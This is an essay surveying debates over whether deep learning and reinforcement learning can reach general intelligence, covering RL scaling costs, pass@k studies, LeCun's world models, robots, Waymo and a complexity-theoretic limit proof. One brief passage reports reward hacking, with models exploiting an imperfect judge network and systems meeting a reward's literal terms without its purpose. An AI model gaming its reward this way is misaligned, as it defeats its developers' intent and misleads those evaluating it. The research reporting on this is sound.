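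The owner could fix this by using the worse score as the reward, which is still one number. A strict priority, such as never giving up any safety for any amount of speed, is harder to express as a single number. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent tracking several rewards separately can adapt almost at once when its owner's priorities change. These are good reasons to design rewards with several parts, but deep networks can learn from such rewards too, so the objection doesn't rule out reaching general intelligence through reinforcement learning.

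Other critics object to the theory's connection to behaviourism. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, finds that it overlaps with radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by its rewards and punishments. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's neglect of what goes on inside the learner. But the theory allows an agent to build and use internal states, as Silver and colleagues point out, and deep networks have many such states.

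### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a more practical successor to the theory, argues that AI has used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that data from a system's own experience will come to matter far more. Its main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, which started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by attempting proofs and having a computer check them.

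Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to get their rewards from the consequences of their actions. An expert who rates a cake from its recipe is guessing, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. A system that learns only from experts' guesses can't discover anything the experts fail to appreciate. They point out that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

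They also suggest how people could steer such a system. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a second network would turn that into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the reward. This partly answers Vamplew's group, since the reward can combine many signals and change with the user's wishes.

Silver and Sutton think that today's technology is a good enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms, so their paper argues against the claim about the whole approach. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around a billion dollars in its first round of funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

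The paper's evidence is its weak point. The paper acknowledges that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from games, where rewards are exact, to real life, where they are many and unclear. But its two main signs that this is changing, AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, both come from subjects in which a computer can check the answer.

### Sutton's case against language models

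In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton argued that language models start in the wrong place. They imitate people who have a model of the world, but he doesn't think this amounts to having one. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, it also can't find out during a conversation whether it said the right thing, because its training on text never defined a right thing to say. He concluded that what a model learns from text can't even serve as prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth.

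Patel replied that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. He mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof, but said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

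This was a large concession, because if a proof checker can supply the missing standard of right and wrong, knowledge from text can be a useful first guess in mathematics, and the same should hold in any other subject with a reliable test. Sutton's remaining argument is the historical one from *The Bitter Lesson*. He said that starting with human knowledge need not do harm, but that in practice researchers grew attached to it and lost to people who did without it. That is a prediction about researchers, and it could be right even if nothing is wrong with starting from text.

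They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton thinks that infants learn by trying things, and that what people share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. Patel objected that no other animal can go to the Moon. Sutton replied that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

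Ilya Sutskever has compared training text to fossil fuel because the supply is limited. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used the comparison to argue that a fuel can run out and still have been necessary, since nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Like the airship, the comparison illustrates a view that needs other support, and the way reinforcement learning works provides some.

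### Training with verifiable rewards, step by step

Consider the question of how many ways five people can sit in a row if two of them refuse to sit together. The answer is 72. A common form of training works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to the question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final number with 72. Suppose two answers match. They receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.
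3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The right answers end up with +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

On similar questions, the model is now more likely to count all 120 arrangements and subtract the 48 in which the two people sit together. Nobody had to show it that method. But the program checked only the final number, so an answer that reached 72 by bad reasoning and luck would have received the same reward.

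### Why learning stalls when success is rare

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. No reward differs from the average, so the weights don't change. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that one answer is right | Groups of eight with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
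| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1 in 131,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,253 | About 1 in 157 |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |

A model that gets each step right half the time would write about a million answers before it had one success to learn from. At 90% per step, it would learn from most groups of answers. Pre-training on text therefore only has to make each correct step likely enough for reinforcement learning to begin, without teaching the model to solve the whole problem. Patel said imitation does this. An untrained network would never get started, because it would pick each token at random from perhaps 100,000 possibilities.

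AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had started from them. This looks like a counterexample, but a program that plays against itself has an advantage that most learners lack. One side wins every game, so even two very weak players produce a steady supply of rewards, whereas a beginner trying to prove theorems does not.

Developers can start with easier problems or give credit for partial progress. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives partial credit to models that search for information before answering a question. The answer earns a reward of up to 1, and retrieving useful evidence adds at most 0.25. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model can still learn from the attempts that found better evidence. But somebody has to decide what counts as progress, which brings back the human knowledge that Sutton wants to leave out.

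### Better odds or new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model choose its best existing ways more often. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to find out which, using a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

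1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model, which has had only pre-training, might have a 5% chance of solving each of the ten problems on a test. After reinforcement learning, it might have an 80% chance of solving seven of them and no chance of solving the other three.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Trained model | 56% | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but it has lost the ability to solve three problems.

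Yue's group found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had dozens or hundreds. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with 1,024 attempts at each, one base model solved every problem its trained version did and four more. The researchers concluded that current training methods make models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason.

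Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, though. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue's group read the reasoning behind some right answers to hard problems and found valid solutions, so luck doesn't explain every right answer. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and counted an attempt only if its reasoning also passed a check by another model. The trained model then did better than the base model, however many attempts they had.

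Longer training also changed the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model succeeded every time on some logic puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt. On some mathematical tests, though, it still solved a narrower range of problems, as in Yue's experiments. Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose types of programming problem that a model never solved, however often it tried. They first rewarded it for each test its programs passed, and then only for passing all of them. After a long stretch with almost no success, its score rose suddenly to nearly perfect.

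Yue's group therefore seems to have found a weakness of the training that was typical in early 2025, not a limit on reinforcement learning. The difference between better odds and new abilities also shrinks as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.9%, it will complete the task about 90% of the time, even though it may have learned no new kind of step.

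### What more reinforcement learning costs

Even if reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities, it may become too expensive. The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. When the model used 100 times as much computing power to think about each question, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

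Ord then compared this with pre-training. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing power to train as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking gives a similar benefit, so Ord put the equivalent for reinforcement learning at 1,000,000 times. A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token.

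According to Ord, developers barely noticed the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability might follow, but that growth would then no longer be cheap. Another millionfold increase would take five years' worth of the world's electricity.

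Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. In a separate study, a better training method produced more than twice the slope of a standard one, although on a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100 and his 1,000,000 to 1,000.

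Epoch AI also reports that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and by December a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score.

The time horizons METR measures were still growing fast in autumn 2026. This doesn't refute Ord, because he expected some further gains and developers rarely publish how much they spend on each kind of training. The growth may also have come from better methods or larger base models. If he is right about the slope, the obstacle is cost, as with the rocket on a heavy planet.

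### Do trained networks only recombine what people wrote?

Doubters are literally right when they say, as they often do, that a network trained on human text can only rearrange it, but every English novel also rearranges 26 letters. The objection matters only if it means that a network can't produce ideas that people would count as new.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model's design, token list and context length fix the set of things it could ever compute. Training changes how likely each of these is but can't add to the set. Thomas therefore compares language models to pocket calculators and thinks they can't correct errors that lie outside the set.

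The set of texts a language model can produce is fixed but enormous. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^50,000 possible texts of 10,000 tokens, including a correct paper on any theory that a person could explain at that length. If a model can't write such a paper, it has failed to find a text that is in the set. Human brains also have a limited number of neurons, and nobody concludes from this that people can't have new ideas.

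Eponon and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that today's networks are bad at recombining what they have learned. They cite models that solved competition problems but failed when the answer to one primary-school sum became part of the next. Training with rewards seems to help. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It became better at applying three or four in a row, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same exercises did not have this effect.

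Games provide older and clearer evidence of new ideas. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn to use that move only on the third or fourth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also quotes Silver on AlphaGo Zero, which over 40 days of training rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Dharna's group concludes that reward-driven systems can create new knowledge. That is beyond doubt in Go, but Go has simple rules and a definite winner.

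### Zahavy's jump

Tom Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof at Google DeepMind, makes a more precise objection in *LLMs can't jump*. He starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to a friend. The diagram has our experiences at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. A scientist deduces statements from the axioms and compares them with experience. But no logical path leads up from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump.

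Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction, finding patterns in data, and increasingly good at deduction, deriving conclusions from axioms. He says they lack a mechanism for abduction, inventing an explanation that neither the data nor the existing theory implies. His example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. Zahavy thinks the idea came from imagining a physical experience, and that machines would need something like a simulation of the physical world to come up with such ideas.

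This is a better argument than the general complaint about recombining, because it is consistent with what models can do and is limited to a specific step they can't take. The argument would be wrong if a model produced a fruitful new set of basic assumptions by itself.

### Three results in mathematics

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models found a proof on October 18, 2026, and that it published the proof eight days later. People posed the conjecture, published the mathematics around it, and discovered that a proof would also settle two other famous problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

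The day after the proof was found, there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Readers can accept the proof without trusting the model or following the argument, as long as someone confirms that the statement in Lean is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind.

Google DeepMind's result of December 2 involved more human guidance. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks down into primes only as 2 × 3, but in some larger number systems it breaks down in more than one way. The class group measures how far a number system is from having a single factorization for every number. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should appear. A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the prediction. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided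 them, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's December report.

The most famous of the three is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The number theorist Levent Alpöge proved it in November, working with Anthropic's Claude. Because a specialist was involved, the proof is weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what a model can do alone, but much stronger evidence of what models can add to an expert's work.

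These results rule out the claim that trained networks can only repeat or lightly rearrange known arguments. Specialists had studied the same literature on local smoothing for 35 years without finding a proof. We can't tell from the results how much reinforcement learning contributed, since the models also learned from text.

Zahavy's argument holds up better, because people had posed all three problems and a proof is part of the path down from the axioms in Einstein's diagram. One could reply that hard proofs often depend on inventing a new object or a new way of looking at the problem, which is also a jump. That seems right, and it makes the boundary between deduction and abduction less sharp than Zahavy's argument requires. But inventing a concept to reach a known goal is easier to reward than inventing a new theory, because a checker can confirm that the goal has been reached.

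### Fields without an automatic checker

A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in the time it takes a doctor to see one patient. Advice about diet may take years to show its effects, and the patient can't go back and try other diets. Silver and Sutton are right that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, but most of them arrive slowly, depend on many other causes and come from situations that happen only once.

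Developers can instead use a judge, either a person or a network trained to predict what people will approve of. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training a model for too long against such a network can make its answers worse. They used one large network in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. As a model trained against a small judge, its score from that judge kept rising, but its score from the large network rose at first and then fell, because the model had found answers that the small judge overrated. Dharna and colleagues collected many similar cases, in which systems met the literal terms of a reward without achieving its purpose.

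Grading answers in more detail improves training. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a model grade medical answers against a list of specific points, and training on these grades worked better than training on a single overall mark. The list still comes from existing knowledge, supplied by people or other models, so the method is better suited to teaching established medicine than to discovering new treatments.

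Simulators are another substitute. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called generating artificial training data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complicated than any program that imitates it. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulator whenever they find that it differs from real roads. Simulation can therefore take reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and games, but only where people understand a subject well enough to build an accurate simulator or the system can learn one for itself.

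Abilities learned in subjects where answers can be checked might also carry over to other subjects. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts this because developers were paying an industry to build practice environments for separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. METR's mixed results on tasks that no program can grade suggest that some ability carries over, but more slowly than one might expect from progress in mathematics.

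Some parts of mathematics also lack a checker. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or whether a new definition will be useful. Physicists do eventually test their theories, but Einstein took eight years to get from his thought about the falling man to a theory that correctly explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. A system that learned only from confirmed predictions would have received no reward during those years.

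Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested testing this directly by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would refute Zahavy's claim, but failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from before 1911 that the model might have been trained on too little.

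## Learning about the physical world

Zahavy thinks Einstein's theory of gravity began with an imagined physical experience. LeCun argues more broadly that no system trained only on text can reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn from seeing and touching things. He supports this with a calculation of how much data a small child takes in.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

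LeCun repeated the calculation in an interview that 金 reported on November 30, 2026. A typical language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he says is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain.

| | Amount | Size of each | Total |
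|---|---|---|---|
| Text, lower figure | 20 trillion tokens | 3 bytes | 60 terabytes |
| Text, higher figure | 30 trillion tokens | 3 bytes | 90 terabytes |
| A four-year-old's vision | 57.6 million seconds | 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun explained the two megabytes in a talk to computer vision researchers, which 雷峰网 transcribed in September as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. Each eye has 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells, but the retina compresses their signals so that about a million nerve fibres can carry them, at roughly one byte a second each. He also said a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text. That is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

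He concludes that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the largest language models get from text, and that text alone will therefore never be enough.

### What the calculation leaves out

The totals are too close to show that text is insufficient. The comparison also depends on LeCun's figure for the supply of text. Epoch AI estimates that there are 300 trillion usable tokens, which would come to 900 terabytes, nearly eight times what the child has seen.

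Bytes are a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Text contains some repetition too. In the 2022 scaling law, the lowest possible loss of 1.69 is equivalent to about 2.4 bits per token, so a perfect predictor could compress the 90 terabytes of text to about 9. Video can be compressed far more, at least when the scenes are simple. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduced each frame from a simulated robot task to 192 numbers, while a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000. A separate network could redraw most of the scene from the 192 numbers, although it lost details such as the exact angle of the gripper.

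A defender of LeCun could reply that repetition helps a learner. Babies can discover that objects persist only because one moment looks much like the next. That is a good reason to learn from video, but it doesn't justify using the number of bytes to measure how much a learner can get from it.

AI models have also been trained on far more video than any child has seen. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*), and a rival model, Cosmos, on 20 million. Those are about 60 and 1,250 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Neither model can handle a cup as reliably as a four-year-old, but the reason isn't a lack of video.

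People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and are as generally intelligent as anyone else, so general intelligence doesn't require that data. LeCun sometimes includes touch in his comparison, and blind children do learn about the world by touching, hearing and moving, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough.

The argument also fits the leading models of 2026 less well than those of 2020, because developers now train them on images and other data as well as text. *Robot-Use Agents* describes systems like Claude as evolved from language models but no longer limited to language. LeCun's wider complaint is that such models handle continuous, noisy data like video badly. Vision was their main weakness in the Google study of easy questions, but it was improving quickly. Text also contains more about the physical world than LeCun expected, as his failed prediction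 about the pushed table showed.

These objections don't refute a more modest version of the argument. Nobody has written down how hard to grip a paper cup or how a wet plate starts to slip, and a description in words would hardly help. LeCun points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher with almost no teaching, while no robot can yet do this in an unfamiliar home. This evidence doesn't depend on the number of bytes.

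LeCun argues that infants do much of their early learning by watching. Babies under three months can barely grasp anything, he says, yet they already learn that hidden objects still exist. He therefore disagrees with people who think, as Sutton does, that infants learn mainly by trying things. His proposed system also starts by watching.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun wants to train a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, but he thinks predicting every pixel is a mistake. If a camera points at the corner of a room, nothing in the current frame shows whether someone is about to walk in. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a model trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel gets the lowest error on average by predicting a half-faded ball in both places, which never happens. Video generators avoid this by producing one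 possible future at a time, but they still have to generate every fine detail, such as each blade of grass.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract description of the next frame. LeWorldModel is a simple one, with about 15 million weights, and LeCun is among its designers. It learns from recordings of a robot or a simulated agent as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns a frame into a list of 192 numbers.
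2. A second network, the predictor, takes this list and the action that came next, and predicts the list for the following frame.
3. The encoder turns the real following frame into its own list. The loss is the squared difference between this list and the predicted one.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the loss.

The encoder can reduce the loss by leaving out whatever is unpredictable, such as the fluttering of leaves, and keeping what follows a pattern, such as the path of a thrown ball. But it can also reduce the loss to zero by producing the same list for every frame, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeWorldModel prevents it by adding a penalty to the loss when the lists are not spread out in a bell curve.

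Maes and colleagues tested what the model had learned by showing it impossible events, as psychologists do with babies. Its prediction error rose much more when an object suddenly moved to a random place than when an object changed colour, so the model was more sensitive to physical surprises than to visual ones.

To plan, the system also needs a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, which the encoder turns into a list of numbers. A program then tries many random sequences of actions in the predictor, without moving the robot. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the goal was (3, 1). If three sequences of actions would lead to (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 0), adding up the differences gives distances of 3, 2 and 1 from the goal. The program tries more sequences like the best ones, and after several rounds the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence found. Then it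 observes the result and makes a new plan.

Working with descriptions also saves time. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a version of V-JEPA 2 plans each action in about 16 seconds, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. The drawback is that people can't understand the model's predictions by looking at them.

### How well it works on real robots

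Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on internet video by having it predict descriptions of hidden parts. They then fixed the encoder's weights and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, could pick up and place objects with arms in two laboratories that were not in its data, without any practice there. But people did part of the planning by supplying two intermediate pictures for each pick-and-place task, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

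Harder tests have produced much weaker results. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested several planners on six tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 trials of each. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of the 120 trials, including only 3 of the 20 in which a cup blocked a drawer it had to open. A new planner practiced on the robot to learn which intermediate goals it could reach. After this practice, it moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12 of the drawer trials. Over all six tasks, it succeeded in 26 trials before practice and 64 after.

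Meta has also tested whether larger models of this kind work better. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as computing power rose, much as it does for language models. Given only a picture of the goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. A rival model that follows written instructions managed 53% on the last task but never succeeded at lifting, though its training was too different for a fair comparison.

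The fitted curve also suggested that RoboJEPA was close to the lowest error it could reach with its existing training and data. But that minimum fell when the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The curve had shown the limit of one design, as the balloon records had before polyethylene film.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised 1.03 billion dollars when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's reporting.

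Its published research addresses a serious weakness of these systems, which is that prediction errors build up over the many small steps of a long plan. LeCun says language models have the same problem when they write long texts. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models on top of one another. The higher ones predict further ahead in less detail, as someone crossing a city plans the streets but not each footstep. In a simulated maze, a single-level model got a four-legged robot to its goal 18% of the time, while a three-level model did so 73% of the time with less computation. The higher levels kept track of the robot's location but mostly lost the position of its legs.

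Extra levels did not always help. The three-level version did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. The researchers only compared its plans with recordings from real robots and did not let it control an arm.

LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero followed this with a study on October 29. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they argue that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If so, size is a poor guide to how well a model represents the world, but a robot still has to turn a good representation into good actions. By early December 2026, AMI Labs had not publicly shown a robot doing useful work, and other groups had run the best-documented trials on real robot arms.

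These systems still use deep learning, since their encoders and predictors are neural networks trained by gradient descent. So even if LeCun's argument is entirely right, it supports only the claim about language models.

### Language models in control of robots

Language models have begun to control robots, and their performance depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that the models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and that even leading models can't control a humanoid without a separate network trained to move it. But they can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise such a network. Newer models are also much better at turning visual input into suitable actions, which is evidence against the view that language models have learned nothing useful about physical space.

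When a language model supervises a controller network, the language model decides what to do, and the controller supplies the balance and coordination that nobody can learn from text. This supports LeCun's point about what words leave out. It also suggests that a language model doesn't have to learn those skills itself if engineers can connect it to a network that has them.

Even a robot that usually succeeds may need a person nearby. If a factory robot handled 500 parts in a shift and packed 96% of them correctly, it would fail with about 20. Homes are harder than factories because on a production line the same parts keep arriving at the same place.

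Robots have improved faster than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of humanoid challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both from video. However, they needed hundreds of demonstrations in which a person operated the robot by remote control. LeCun objects to this kind of training because the data for one task is of little use for the next.

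### A teenager's 20 hours

LeCun's favourite example is driving. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, usually without crashing. Car companies have billions of hours of recordings of what human drivers saw and did, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun adds that engineers have built a great deal into the cars that come closest, including explicit models of the world around the car, rather than simply having them imitate those recordings.

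Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxis, is an example of such engineering. It began as a Google project in 2009. Its cars combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, use detailed maps, and can get advice from human staff. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 11 million hours, over 500,000 times as long as LeCun's teenager practices.

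The comparison is unfair to Waymo in some ways. Most of those miles were ordinary journeys, and the company didn't need them to teach its cars the basics. The teenager also starts with about 100,000 waking hours of experience of how things move and how people behave, so the 20 hours are more like the 62 hours of robot video that Meta added to a million hours of other video. LeCun would accept this, since he wants machines to acquire that background before they learn to drive. A teenager who passes a driving test is also not yet a safe driver, since new drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced ones.

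Waymo's cars are safer than experienced drivers. In the company's analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

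One can take this history as evidence that driving never needed general intelligence. A Waymo car can't load a dishwasher or learn a card game, yet it does a demanding job more safely than people do. A machine doesn't have to understand the world as people do to drive a taxi. In many other jobs, enough data and engineering may also make up for a lack of general ability.

The freeway closures support a less favorable interpretation. A person who has never seen a line of patrol cars across a road will still guess that the police want everyone to stop. Crash statistics barely measure this ability, because they mostly reflect the ordinary situations that make up nearly all driving. General intelligence matters most in the rare situations that neither the recordings nor the engineers covered.

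Both interpretations are reasonable and compatible, since a narrow system can be safer than people on average and still behave foolishly when something unusual happens. But a handful of incidents doesn't show that the cars handle unusual events worse than people do, because human drivers also enter closed roads and ignore the police. The incidents are also weak evidence for LeCun's theory. A car that tried to get around the patrol cars may have lacked knowledge of what they were for, but that is knowledge about people, which a language model can learn from text. The harder part may have been recognising the situation from the car's sensors in time.

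Waymo can make up for some of this by correcting mistakes centrally. One software change can reach every car, whereas a human driver who mistakenly enters a closed road teaches nobody else. Enough corrections could make the cars extremely safe even if they still couldn't handle a new kind of problem the first time it came up. A fairer test of LeCun's view would therefore measure how often a car correctly handles events unlike any that engineers have seen.

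## Attempts to prove a limit mathematically

Physicists can rule out flying an airship to the Moon without building one, because they know the air runs out on the way. Critics of deep learning could rule it out as a route to general intelligence in the same way if they could prove that training can't produce it. The most ambitious attempt at such a proof is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

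### The Ingenia theorem

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who can collect any number of error-free examples, each recording a situation and what a person did in it. The engineer can also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Van Rooij's group calls the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Each situation, s, is a string of up to n zeros and ones, and each behaviour is another string. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

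probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the score from random guessing, which is 25% if only one of four possible behaviours is human-like. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that is right 25.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method can fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

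A problem of size n is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For an intractable problem, every method eventually takes longer than any such power, and the time often doubles with each extra bit, growing as 2ⁿ. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At n = 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

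The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A box produces pairs, each with a string of n bits and a single answer bit. Either some short, fast program can predict the answer bit perfectly, or no short program can predict it noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to work out which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

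Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve the puzzle:

1. Give the method pairs from the box, as if the strings were situations and the answer bits were what people did.
2. Test the program it produces on new pairs from the box.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, the answer bits are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.

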